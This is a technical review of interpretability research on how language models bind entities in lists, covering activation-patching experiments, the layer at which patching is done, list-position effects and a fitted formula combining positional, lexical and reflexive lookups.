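The result of a patch depends heavily on its layer. If the experimenter patches too early, the final token doesn't yet hold any information about Ann, and the answer is still "tea". If the experimenter patches too late, the vector already contains the answer "pie", which the reflexive lookup also predicts. Patching one layer too late can therefore make a model look almost purely reflexive. In Gemma-3 4B, Enouen and Galhotra found a mixture of lookups at layer 23 and almost only apparently reflexive answers at layer 24.

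Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose the last layer at which patching the final token doesn't simply copy the counterfactual answer. At that layer the patched model gives the counterfactual answer no more often than chance, and in the next two layers it gives that answer in most trials. This comparison works for questions with a weak reflexive lookup, but when the lookup is strong, a high rate of counterfactual answers is expected even before the model has retrieved anything.

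Enouen and Galhotra therefore choose the layer with a modified counterfactual prompt whose answer is a word that does not occur in the original list. If the patched model produces this word, it can only have come from the patched vector, so the model must already have retrieved it. They repeat the test layer by layer and stop at the last layer before such answers begin to appear. For the original nine models they keep the layers from the earlier work:

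| Family | Model size and patched layer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 18; 9B: 28; 27B: 25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 31; 7B: 22; 32B: 51; 72B: 62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 16; 70B: 35 |

Model size doesn't predict the layer. It is earlier in the largest Gemma 2 model than in the middle one, and later in the smallest Qwen2.5 model than in the next larger one. Experimenters have to search for it in each model separately.

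The boundary is also less sharp in some models than in others. In Gemma-4 2B, the new word begins to appear in a few trials just after layer 24, but the model has fully retrieved it only from layer 30. Enouen and Galhotra chose layer 24 because they preferred patching too early to counting already retrieved answers as reflexive lookups. They ran these searches only on the boxes task, with one kind of question, and used the same layer for all 29 combinations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the layer was the same for boxes and music. If retrieval came earlier in one of the other tasks, some of that task's reflexive share would consist of answers the model had already retrieved.

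Studies also differ in which tokens they patch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe patching the last token. Enouen and Galhotra patch four tokens near the end of the prompt in each instruction-tuned model (the question mark, a colon, and two chat-format tokens). If unpatched tokens near the end also hold information about the original question, later layers can use it to restore the original answer. Patching several tokens removes more of this information, though some models still gave the original answer fairly often.

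### Limits of the design

The reflexive prediction is always the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt. A vector that points to "pie" and a vector that already contains "pie" both lead to the answer "pie", so TargetRebind alone cannot distinguish them. Choosing the right layer makes the second possibility less likely, and a separate set of prompts with missing words tests it directly.

Patching the network also replaces the whole vector, so the place, the name and the pointer from the counterfactual run all arrive together, whereas in the programs an experimenter can set $P$ to 2 and leave everything else alone. The answer "jam" shows that the positional signal outweighed the other two. It doesn't show what the positional signal would have done without competition, or that the three signals occupy separate parts of the vector.

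The competition between lookups is artificial, because on an ordinary prompt the place, the name and the pointer all lead to "tea". A signal that never determines the answer in the patched runs could still make the model more confident on ordinary text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made one check of this in gemma-2-2b-it, using the music task. They built pairs in which the positional prediction agreed with the reflexive one, for questions about the first entity, or with the lexical one, for questions about the last. The model consistently gave the answer on which the two lookups agreed, but the check doesn't show how much each lookup contributed.

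Every entity occurs in only one group, which makes the predictions unambiguous but leaves out the repetition common in real text. If Ann loved both ale and pie, the lexical program would match two groups and have no rule for choosing between them. And when a list contains "pie" only once, a pointer to the word can't be distinguished from a pointer to that particular occurrence. In the patched runs, however, a pointer that originates in the second group of the counterfactual list has to lead to "pie" in the third group of the original list, so it cannot depend on the exact place where it originated. It must at least partly identify the word, which is why Enouen and Galhotra class the lexical and reflexive lookups together as "semantic".

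$P$ is ambiguous in a similar way. In all these lists, the second name and the second food are both in the second group. A model that stored "second food" would behave the same as one that stored "second group", but the two would behave differently if somebody in the list loved two foods or none.

Mechanism shares are based only on the model's top answer, so they can credit one lookup with an answer that several produced together. Suppose a blurred positional signal adds 2 points to "jam" and 1 point to each of its neighbours, "ale" and "pie", while the lexical signal adds 1.5 points to "ale". "Ale" wins by 2.5 to 2, and the trial counts as lexical, but without the point from the positional signal "ale" would have lost by 1.5 to 2. The probabilities the model gives to all the other answers contain more information about how the signals combine, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues fit a formula to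 those as well.

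## How the balance shifts with list position, list length and clause order

In a list of twenty groups, gemma-2-2b-it finds entities by their order mainly near the two ends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched its final token at layer 18 with the TargetRebind pairs and sorted the trials by *positional index*, the place that a positional lookup would use in the original list. The patched model answered almost exclusively by order when the index was at the start or end, even though the lexical and reflexive lookups led to other groups. Only about 20 per cent of answers matched the positional prediction when the index was in the middle. The share of positional answers forms a U when plotted against the index, and the lexical and reflexive lookups have most of their effect in the middle.

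### Near misses in the middle

A positional share of 20 per cent means that position doesn't explain most of the trials. Some of the other answers follow the name or the pointer, and many are mixed outcomes. If the mixed outcomes were random guesses, they would be spread evenly across the list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with a *confusion matrix*, a grid with one row for each positional index and one column for each group the model could answer from. Each cell gives the percentage of that row's trials in which the model answered from that column's group. The team left out answers that matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. A precise positional lookup would put every remaining answer on the diagonal, where the row and column numbers are equal. The actual answers became rarer with distance from the diagonal. With an index of 10, for example, the model was more likely to answer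 wrongly from group 9 than from group 3.

Order therefore influences many answers that the positional share doesn't count. In Enouen and Galhotra's pooled results, which cover all 29 combinations of task and question, the same Gemma model gave the positional answer in 26.2 per cent of trials, the lexical answer in 16.9 per cent and the reflexive answer in 23.6 per cent. In 31.1 per cent it gave an answer that matched none of the lookups, and in 2.2 per cent the patch had no effect. If every unexplained answer were a near miss by the positional lookup, order would account for about 57 per cent of trials, more than twice the positional share. This is an upper estimate, because some of the unexplained answers probably have other causes.

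The team describes the positional signal in the middle of the list as *diffuse*, based on the model's *logits*, the scores it gives to candidate answers before converting them to probabilities. Averaged over many trials with the same index, the scores form a tall, narrow peak when the index is near either end of the list and a low, wide hill when it is in the middle. The team later fitted a curve to this changing width.

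An average of this kind has two possible explanations. The model might give similar scores to several neighbouring groups in every trial, or it might strongly favour one group each time, but often the wrong one, so that the scores look spread out only when averaged. The difference matters for how the lookups could work together, because weak evidence from the name would be enough to select the right group among similar scores, but stronger evidence would be needed to override a strong preference for the wrong group. The confusion matrix can't distinguish these cases, because it records only one answer per trial.

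Part of the U would also appear if the signal were equally blurred everywhere. An error at group 10 can go in either direction, whereas at group 1 there is nothing on one side. Suppose the blur is symmetric, order alone determines the answer, and the model hits the exact group with probability $p$ in the middle. Any error that would take it past the end of the list leaves it at the end, so the probability of a hit there is

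$$\frac{1+p}{2}$$

With $p = 0.2$, this gives 60 per cent at the first and last groups. This edge effect is substantial but doesn't account for the whole pattern, because it helps only the two outermost groups, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order dominates for early and late groups more generally. It also doesn't explain why the average scores are more concentrated there.

### Probes for list position

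The blur might arise when the model uses its order code, or the code itself might be imprecise. To investigate, Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected vectors at the listed entities and at the final token, in every layer, for lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. They trained a multinomial logistic regression probe to predict a group's place from these vectors. The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates for each possible place and predicts the place with the highest sum, so it can separate two places only if a flat boundary divides their vectors.

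The probe easily identified the first and last groups, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped substantially. A principal component analysis of the twenty-group lists showed the same overlap. Separation got worse as lists got longer. These vectors came from ordinary prompts, so patching did not cause the overlap.

Comparing accuracy across list lengths is less informative than comparing positions within a list. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time with five groups and 5 per cent with twenty, so accuracy inevitably falls somewhat as lists get longer. Groups at the ends of a list also have an advantage because they have only one neighbour, as they do in the patching results. The probe can only separate groups with a flat boundary, so it may miss distinctions that later layers could use.

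*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from a different task that fits the U-shaped pattern. The team gave CodeLlama-13B a description of seven boxes, followed by two sentences that each put a new object into a box. A question about one of those two boxes then had two correct answers, the original object and the added one. For the counterfactual prompt, the team shuffled the seven descriptions and the two later sentences separately, and replaced all the objects. When they patched the final token in the middle layers, the model followed the patched-in order more often for the added object than for the original one. Tang and colleagues note that this is consistent with a stronger positional signal near the ends of a text. The support is weak, though, because the added object had only two possible places and the original object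 had seven.

### The target's place in its clause

The positional lookup is unreliable in the middle of the list whichever entity the question asks for. The target slot determines which of the other two lookups makes up for it. With three entities per group, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern:

| Target slot | Example question in the music task | Main lookup besides order |
|---|---|---|
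| 1 | Who played pop on the guitar? | Reflexive |
| 2 | What music did Mary play on the guitar? | Both |
| 3 | On which instrument did Mary play pop? | Lexical |

This is what the direction of attention predicts.

The pattern might instead depend on the kind of entity. In eight of the nine tasks with three entities, the first is a person, so a model that used pointers for people and names for everything else would show much the same pattern. Two tasks count against this explanation. In the programming task the person comes second, after a variable name, and in the boxes task the first entity is an object such as a pen. Gur-Arieh and colleagues still report the same dependence on slot across all ten tasks, in both gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it. Enouen and Galhotra also found it in each of their 22 models when they averaged over tasks.

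The experiments don't fully separate the effect of the slot from that of the search direction. A question about the middle entity that names only the person should favour the lexical lookup, and one that names only the instrument should favour the reflexive lookup, even though the slot is the same. This prediction is untested because all the three-entity questions name both.

### When two predictions are close together

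The shares so far measure the three lookups as separate competitors. To see how the lookups affect one another, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the positional index at 6 and the reflexive index at 14, varied the lexical index across a range of list positions, and averaged the model's scores for every group.

The scores showed a bump at each of the three places. The lexical and reflexive bumps were sharp spikes that raised one group and left its neighbours alone, while the positional bump was wide. Their heights depended on the distance between them:

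- When the lexical index was close to 6, the lexical spike grew and the positional bump shrank.
- When the lexical and positional indices were far apart, neither signal affected the other.
- When the lexical index was close to 14, the lexical spike shrank.

The team calls this pattern "competitive synergy". Adding the positional and lexical signals explains part of it. The positional bump is wide, so a group next to group 6 already has a raised score before the lexical signal adds to it. But addition doesn't explain why the score at group 6 falls.

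Competition for attention could explain both changes. An attention head computes its weights by raising $e$ to the power of each match score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose that in one head, order adds 2 points to group 6 and 1 point to each neighbour, the name adds 1.5 points to one group, and the other groups score zero. If the name leads to group 12, group 6 receives 22 per cent of the attention and group 12 receives 13 per cent. If the name leads to group 7, its points add to those from order, so group 7 receives 31 per cent and group 6 falls to 19 per cent.

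This toy calculation reproduces the interaction between the name and the order, but not between the name and the pointer. The name and pointer signals are both sharp, so they shouldn't overlap when they lead to neighbouring groups. The loss of lexical strength near group 14 must have another cause, which the averaged scores don't show. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took similar measurements in gemma-2-2b-it while moving the positional or the reflexive index instead. They took more in qwen2.5-7b-it, some of them on the sports task.

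The lexical lookup also depends on list position. When the team sorted trials from the boxes task by the lexical index, they found weaker effects at the edges of the list and stronger ones in the middle. The network apparently differs in this respect from the small program that defines the lookup, where a name works equally well at any position.

### More groups, more text and different wording

Longer lists contain more groups and also more words, and either might blur the order code. Gur-Arieh and colleagues first varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 on the boxes and music tasks, in gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, with questions whose target came last. At every length the positional lookup worked well for the first and last groups. In the middle it became less effective as the list grew. (The three-group lists are the least informative, since it takes four groups to separate all the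 predictions.)

To test whether the amount of text was responsible, they then padded the shorter lists with filler until each was as long as a list of twenty groups. The padding changed the shares slightly, but the results still depended on the number of groups. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that the order code hardly responds to filler placed before a list.

But the padding test covers a narrow range of lengths. Twenty short clauses come to perhaps two hundred tokens, so the test shows that a hundred extra tokens matter less than ten extra groups, but it doesn't rule out an effect from longer padding.

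In a separate experiment, the team wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted them between the groups of a boxes list. They increased the filler in steps, up to 500 tokens between neighboring groups, or about 10,000 in all. In gemma-2-2b-it, the pattern changed little until the text was more than ten times its original length. After that, the lexical share fell, the positional and mixed shares rose a little, and the confusion matrix became fuzzier, especially for early groups. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

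The positional share rose while the order code became less precise. This can happen because the share depends on the strength of the positional signal relative to competing signals. If the lexical signal weakens faster than the positional one, order will determine more answers even though it has become less reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the positional lookup in this experiment as strengthening at the expense of the lexical lookup. The shares support only the more limited conclusion that order determined the answer more often.

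The last control varied the wording. The team wrote twelve versions of the clause for the boxes task and twelve for the music task, and chose one at random for each group. One object might be "stored in" its box while the next "ended up in" its box. In both gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, the results were essentially the same as before, including the effect of the target slot. The models can therefore keep track of clause order even when the wording varies. But the published examples all keep the object before the box. A clause such as "Box A holds the pen" would be a harder test, because it would change the target slot without changing the question.

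### A possible link to "lost in the middle"

Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near the beginning or end, which is called the *lost in the middle* effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the results of the filler experiment might explain this effect. In a short text, a precise lexical signal compensates for the imprecise order code in the middle of the list. As the text becomes very long, the lexical signal weakens and the order code becomes noisier, so the model may have no reliable way to select the right group.

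The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one task, and the match is imperfect because at 10,000 tokens the positional signal was weakest from the second group to about halfway through the list, rather than around the middle. The model's design might also contribute. According to Enouen and Galhotra, half of the layers in Gemma 2 models let a token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In those layers, tokens in a question at the end of a 10,000-token text can't attend directly to the first half of the list. This could weaken the signal from early groups regardless of whether other models have a weaker signal in the middle of a list, but it wouldn't explain why the first group is an exception.

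A direct test would check whether an unpatched model begins to make mistakes where both signals are weak. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compare the U-shaped curve to human memory, in which people tend to favour the first and last items they encounter. The resemblance between the two curves doesn't imply a common cause.

### Winning a conflict and contributing to an answer

All the shares come from prompts designed to make the mechanisms point to different groups. Enouen and Galhotra describe the method as identifying which mechanism "dominates a given prediction", which is narrower than measuring how much each one contributes. If order added 10 points to its group's score in every trial and the name added 9 to its own group's, the positional share would be 100 per cent and the lexical share zero. On an ordinary prompt, where both lead to the same group, the name would supply almost half of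 the winning score.

Forcing the signals to conflict may also change them. Liu and Chen cite Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. The TargetRebind prompts differ in both their pairings and their questions, so the patched vector may be far from the one it replaces. Training also did little to prepare the network for conflicts between a name, its position and its partner. Grant and colleagues warn that behaviour in such a state can differ from behaviour on real text.

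As lists grow, accuracy stays above 98 per cent, even though Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that models rely less on position. This is one reason to think the lexical and reflexive lookups matter on ordinary prompts, since an imprecise order code could not achieve that accuracy alone. In Enouen and Galhotra's pooled figures for the small Gemma model, positional and unexplained answers together make up 57.3 per cent of trials, and fewer than half of these match the exact group. If the order code is this imprecise on ordinary text, a model that used only order would answer most questions wrongly.

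The patched runs could exaggerate the blur, however, because the model has to match an order code from one list with the codes in another, and the code for "tenth" may vary with the surrounding words. On an ordinary prompt, both sides of the match come from the same list. The probes don't settle this, because they too have to recognise a position across many different prompts. Two groups could be easy to separate within each list and still overlap across a thousand pooled lists. The team also removed the competition by using counterfactual prompts whose names or targets did not occur in the original list. The answers still spread around the positional index, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the match was again between two different lists.

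The attention-blocking experiment avoids this problem because it transplants nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the query entity in the question from attending to any entity in the list, and still found 90 per cent accuracy on questions whose target came second. The query entity could not retrieve its group's place from the list, but the final token could still look up the word itself. Unless another token in the question supplied the place, the lexical lookup was nearly sufficient for ordinary questions of this kind. The result doesn't show how much this lookup contributes when the order code is also available.

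When the positional lookup pointed to the same answer as the lexical or reflexive one, gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave that answer, which suggests that the model adds the signals together rather than using one lookup at a time. If it used one at a time, it would still rely on position alone in some trials, and many of those would end in near misses, where the answer comes from a neighbouring group. If it adds the signals, position boosts several neighbouring groups and the sharper lexical or reflexive signal selects the right one among them, so near misses should largely disappear.

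Measuring how much each signal adds requires dividing up the score itself. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this for attention and applies it to binding in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The method splits a head's match score for a token into parts due to particular features, plus a remainder that those features don't explain. It can therefore estimate how much each feature adds even when all of them favour the same token.

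## Tests of whether the reflexive lookup uses a pointer or the answer

In the main prompt pair, the patched model answers "pie" whether the patch carries a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself, so reflexive answers alone don't show that the model uses a pointer.

The distinction between a pointer and the answer matters most for questions about the first entity in a group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in gemma-2-2b-it, reflexive answers to these questions completely replace lexical ones. They acknowledge that, at first glance, the final token seems to contain the answer already.

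In the belief stories that Prakash and colleagues used, new drinks made it possible to distinguish order codes from answers. Distinguishing a pointer from the answer likewise requires a counterfactual answer that isn't in the original list.

### A target that is missing from the original list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual prompt so that its answer was a new word. With the target first in its group, the test looks like this:

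| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Max, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | Who loves tea? | Who loves pie? |
| Correct answer | Tim | Max |

If the patched vector contains the answer, the model should answer "Max", because it no longer needs the list. If the vector contains a pointer to "Max", later layers will search the original list for a word that isn't there, so the answer must come from another signal. The positional lookup predicts "Joe", from the second group, and the lexical lookup predicts "Pete", who loves pie in the original list. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "Tim".

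An attention head returns something even when its search fails, because its attention weights always sum to one. Suppose a head compares a pointer with twenty names, and a matching name scores 4 while the others score 0. The match receives $e^4/(e^4+19)$, or 74 per cent, of the attention. If no name matches, each receives 5 per cent, and the head returns a nearly even blend of all twenty. This blend favours no name, so even a blurred order code could then determine the answer.

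In gemma-2-2b-it, patching at the retrieval layer made the model answer with the counterfactual target for the ordinary prompt pairs but not for the modified ones. With the modified pairs, the model relied on order instead, and its answers clustered around the positional index.

The paper's printed example is less informative than the experiment. In the example, the target comes last and the question in both prompts is "What does Ann love?", so the lexical prediction is the same as the original answer, "ale". The reported results come from questions whose target comes first, where the reflexive lookup is strongest.

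### The same patch one layer later

The model might also fail to output "Max" because it learned to answer from the text and so suppresses any word that the text doesn't contain. The vector at the retrieval layer could then hold the answer "Max" itself, and later layers could prevent the model from giving it.

To test whether later layers suppressed "Max" because the original list didn't contain it, the team repeated the patch one layer later, where the model has already retrieved the answer. The patched model now answered "Max", so suppression in the remaining layers cannot explain why the earlier patch failed to produce it.

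This control leaves out one layer. After the first patch, the next layer processes the vector together with the original list. After the second patch, the vector has already been through that layer in the counterfactual run. The control would therefore miss a component that suppressed the word only in that layer. But such a component would have to compare the word with the list and suppress it unless it found a match, which would make it hard to distinguish from a pointer lookup.

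The test also doesn't rule out that the patched vector carries part of the answer. Mechanism shares are based only on the highest-scoring word, so the vector could raise the score of "Max" a little without making it the highest. When Enouen and Galhotra ran the same kind of test in Gemma-4 2B, the new word took about six layers to go from being retrieved in a few trials to full retrieval. The score of "Max" at the retrieval layer would show whether part of the answer had already arrived.

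### Removing the query entity

A parallel test removes the word that the lexical lookup needs. It can use the same two lists, with the questions "What does Tim love?" in the original prompt and "What does Max love?" in the counterfactual. The predictions become:

| What the patched vector contains | Answer |
|---|---|
| The place "second" | jam |
| The name "Max" | no match |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
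| The finished answer | pie |

At the retrieval layer, the model again relied only on order, which shows that the lexical lookup needs the name to occur in the original list. This result is also further evidence that the vector did not yet contain the finished answer. "Pie" was in the original list, so a tendency to suppress absent words would not have blocked it. If the vector had contained "pie", or a strong pointer to it, the model should have given that answer. One layer later, the model did give the counterfactual answer.

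The result also fits the argument from the direction of attention, which predicts a weak pointer when the target comes last.

In at least one version of the paper, the captions for these results probably have the two conditions reversed. They list the query entity as missing in questions about the first entity and the target as missing in questions about the second, but the main experiment removes the target in questions about the first entity. If the captions were right, each test would leave the stronger of the two non-positional lookups intact, and the models' complete reliance on order would be hard to explain.

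### Blocking attention to the target

Removing a word changes the prompt, so the team also ran a test that left the target in the original list. They patched the final token as before, but prevented it from attending to the counterfactual target in that list. If the patch carries the answer itself, the model should still output the target, because the final token no longer needs to read the word, whereas a pointer should fail as it does when the word is missing.

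The model did not answer with the counterfactual target when it could not attend to it, but it did when attention was blocked at a layer where the model had already retrieved the answer.

This test complements the missing-word test because the prompt contains every word that the patched model might give. A component that checks whether the answer occurs anywhere in the text would therefore not reject it, unless that component checks through the same blocked connection. The result also shows that the final token has to read the target at the target's own position in the list.

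### Swapping the codes inside the list

The code at the final token must originally come from the list. To find out where each kind of information is stored, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the entity tokens in gemma-2-2b-it on the boxes task, in three experiments called PosSwap, LexSwap and RefSwap.

PosSwap and LexSwap both start from "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?", whose answer is Q. For both "A" and "Q", the team copied the vector at that letter in a counterfactual prompt to the same letter in the original. This changed the information that the model had stored with each letter, but not the letter itself.

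| Experiment | Counterfactual list | Change at "A" | Answer if the model uses the changed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PosSwap | ball in box Q, pen in box A | Place changes from first to second | A |
| LexSwap | ball in box A, pen in box Q | Partner changes from "pen" to "ball" | A |

In PosSwap, the ball is still the second object in the original list, but the code for "second" is now at "A". The name still leads to "Q" because each letter keeps its partner. In LexSwap, the positions stay the same, but the label "ball" moves to "A". Each experiment therefore changes only the order or only the name, so that the two lead to different letters.

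RefSwap tests the code that the reflexive lookup uses for questions such as "What is in box Q?" The answer here is the object, and the "Q" in the list stores a code that originated at the object before it. If this code came from "pen" rather than "ball", the model should answer "pen".

All three swaps redirected the answer almost as reliably as patching the final token did. The positional and lexical swaps worked in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive swap worked in layers 6 to 12.

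### The route to the final token

The team then blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information reaches the final token. When they stopped the final token from attending to the query entity in the question, accuracy fell from 98 to 37 per cent. The important layers were 11 to 16, whichever entity the question asked for.

The remaining 37 per cent depended largely on the token just after the query entity. When the team also stopped the final token from attending to that token, accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Blocking only this second connection lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The next token apparently holds a copy of the information, which the model uses when the direct connection is blocked. Consistent with this, accuracy fell to 6 per cent when the team blocked the direct connection and also stopped the next token from attending to the query entity. Nearly all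 the information that identifies the answer therefore passes through the query entity in the question.

How it gets there depends on the kind of question. For questions whose target came first, cutting the query entity off from its earlier occurrence reduced accuracy to 6 per cent and was most effective in layers 8 to 12. These are mostly the same layers in which the reflexive swap worked.

For questions whose target came second, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even when the query entity could not attend to any entity in the list. It was slightly lower, at 86 per cent, when the team blocked attention only to the correct answer, again in every layer. One possible reason is that blocking a single token moves its share of the attention to other tokens, including wrong answers, whereas blocking all the entities blocks the wrong answers too. But the difference is only four points, and the team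 doesn't explain it.

### Why the pointer needs an extra retrieval

These results fit the proposal that the model first has to fetch a code for Tim to answer "Who loves tea?", but not to answer "What does Tim love?"

Put together, the experiments suggest this sequence for "Who loves tea?" in gemma-2-2b-it:

| Layers | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | "Tea" in the list holds a code that originated at "Tim" | RefSwap |
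| 8–12 | "Tea" in the question fetches the code | Blocking attention to the list |
| 11–16 | The final token collects the code from the question | Blocking attention to the query entity |
| 16–18 | The final token holds the code but not the answer | Final-token patches and the missing-word test |
| From 19 | The final token holds the answer | The same patches one layer later |

The overlaps are expected because information doesn't have to move in a single layer, and a swap can work as long as some later component still reads the altered vector. Positional and lexical swaps work until about layer 19, when the final token reads the answer from the list.

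Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the reflexive signal appears earlier because it requires an additional retrieval. The comparison with the lexical lookup supports this well, because cutting the question off from the list ruins the model's answers to one kind of question but barely affects its answers to the other.

The comparison with the positional lookup is less convincing. That lookup also needs two retrievals, since the model has to find the place of the query entity before it can find the target with the same place. PosSwap altered the order code at the target, which the model uses in the last step, while RefSwap altered a code at the query entity, which the model uses in the first. The difference in timing could therefore arise because the swaps affect different steps, rather than because the lookups differ. The belief experiments suggest that this is at least part of the reason,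 since the original order codes were mostly in earlier layers than the copies stored at the drinks. A fairer comparison in Gemma would swap the order codes at the query entities and check whether those swaps also work in layers 6 to 12.

The block probably removes the group's order code as well as the pointer, so the fall to 6 per cent does not measure the effect of the pointer alone. The case for a pointer therefore needs both this result and the main prompt pairs, where order and the target lead to different answers and the model follows the target.

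### What the pointer contains

The word "pointer" describes how the model uses a code, whatever the code contains. In the lookback account, even an internal code for the identity of the word "Tim" would count as a pointer. The tests rule out a finished answer at the retrieval layer, but they don't show that the pointer contains anything beyond the target word's identity.

The finished answer may be little more than the pointer's identity information in another form. The final layers can turn the answer directly into a high score for "Max", while the pointer must first be matched to "Max" in the list. The experiments establish this difference in function, but they don't show how different the two vectors are or whether the model converts one into the other.

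Identity alone may not determine which token the model reads. "What does Max love?" requires a search for "Max" that ends at his food, whereas "Who loves pie?" requires one that ends at "Max". Both the word "Max" and the food after it can carry information about his name, so if both searches used exactly the same code, something else would have to distinguish the two tokens. The codes might include a marker for the entity itself or its partner, different attention heads might perform the two searches, or the question might indicate whether the answer is a person or a food.

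It is also unclear how closely the pointer has to match the word, because the missing-word tests either keep the target in the list or replace it with a different entity. A useful next test would put "soda" in the counterfactual list and the closely related "cola" in the original. If the pointer led to "cola", it would have to encode some of the meaning of "soda" as well as the particular word.

The score-splitting method of Lee and colleagues could show whether the pointer uses the same dimensions as the lexical code if it were applied to questions whose target comes first. Other pointers contain no word. For example, in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), patched attention patterns direct the model to a place in the list, whatever object is there.

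### How far the layer map applies

Results from models other than gemma-2-2b-it also support the missing-word test. Enouen and Galhotra used it to choose the retrieval layer in thirteen other instruction-tuned models. The transition is especially clear in Gemma-3 4B, where the patched model always gave the new word one layer after the retrieval layer. Gemma-4 4B also has a clear transition, after layer 29. In Gemma-3 27B, 42.5 per cent of all patched answers were reflexive at the chosen layer. One would expect this if pointers were common before the answer arrived, provided that the layer, which they chose with one kind of boxes question, also suits the other tasks.

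They also ran the test on six checkpoints of small models with 665 million parameters and 30 layers. Layer 15 was the last layer before retrieval in all six. Reflexive answers made up only 1.3 to 2.1 per cent of the total on the boxes task, so the test provides little evidence about pointers in these models and mainly shows when the answer arrives.

The earlier steps have much narrower support. The three swaps and the attention-blocking experiments were all done on gemma-2-2b-it, so they give no reason to expect layers 6 to 12 to have the same role in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the retrieval layer is layer 16, which is earlier than the point where the positional and lexical swaps stop working in gemma-2-2b-it.

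Some architectures also restrict the layers at which each step can happen. In Gemma-4 2B, a token can attend to the whole prompt only at every fifth layer, starting with layer 4. Enouen and Galhotra found that patching first affected the answer at layer 19, that lexical answers rose sharply at layer 24, and that retrieval was complete immediately after layer 29. All three are full-attention layers. If the prompt is longer than the attention span of the other layers, the question's tokens can receive a code from a distant part of the list only at a full-attention layer or through intermediate tokens. The same sequence of lookups would then proceed in jumps, and its layer map would be quite different from that of gemma-2-2b-it.

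## A fitted formula for how the three lookups combine

Counting top answers cannot show how several lookups contribute to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a formula that predicts every candidate answer's score from the three places the lookups lead to. They then fitted it to the patched network's probabilities.

### The formula, term by term

Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups in the original list to which the positional, lexical and reflexive lookups lead. The formula gives the target in group $i$ the score

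$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred at the positional index:

$$\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(i-i_P)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The number $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. The area under a Gaussian is fixed, so a wider curve is also a lower one, and a blurred positional signal is automatically weak at its centre. The width depends on the place in the list through a quadratic function:

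$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

When $\alpha$ is negative this is an arch, which can be low at both ends of the list and high in between.

The other two terms, lexical and reflexive, are spikes, meaning each affects the score of only one group. In the lexical term, $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ equals 1 for the group at the lexical index and 0 for every other group. The size of the spike comes from a table of learned weights with one entry for each place in the list, and the reflexive term has its own table. A softmax over the targets in the list then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{Y_i}/\sum_j e^{Y_j}$.

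### A worked example

The weights in this example are illustrative, not fitted. The list has twenty groups, the question is about the last entity in a group, and the reflexive term is ignored. The positional weight is 10 and the lexical weight is 2 at every place. With $\alpha=-10$, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the width is 0.5 at group 20 and 3 at group 10. The name leads to group 3 in both cases.

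| | Order leads to group 20 | Order leads to group 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the positional curve | 0.5 | 3 |
| Score of the group that order favours | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Score of group 3, which the name favours | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Probability of the group that order favours | 99% | 9% |
| Probability of group 3 | 0.3% | 18% |

The lexical weight is the same in both columns. It is the larger of the two in the second column only because the positional peak has dropped below it. With these numbers, the lexical lookup outweighs the positional one whenever the name leads to a distant group and the positional index is between 4 and 16, which is enough to produce the U-shaped curve of positional answers.

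The name leads only narrowly in the middle. Groups 7 to 13 together have 48 per cent of the probability, so an answer sampled from this distribution would come from near group 10 more often than from group 3.

If the name leads to group 11 instead, right beside the positional index, its spike adds to the positional curve there. Group 11 then has a score of 3.3 and a probability of 44 per cent, while the probability of group 10 falls from 9 to 6 per cent. The formula therefore reproduces some of the observed interaction between the name and the order.

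### Combined causal models

The formula turns the three separate programs into a single causal model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the idea from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025). Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 and looked for partial sums inside it. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, every program with a definite hypothesis about partial sums matched the network on some interventions and failed on others.

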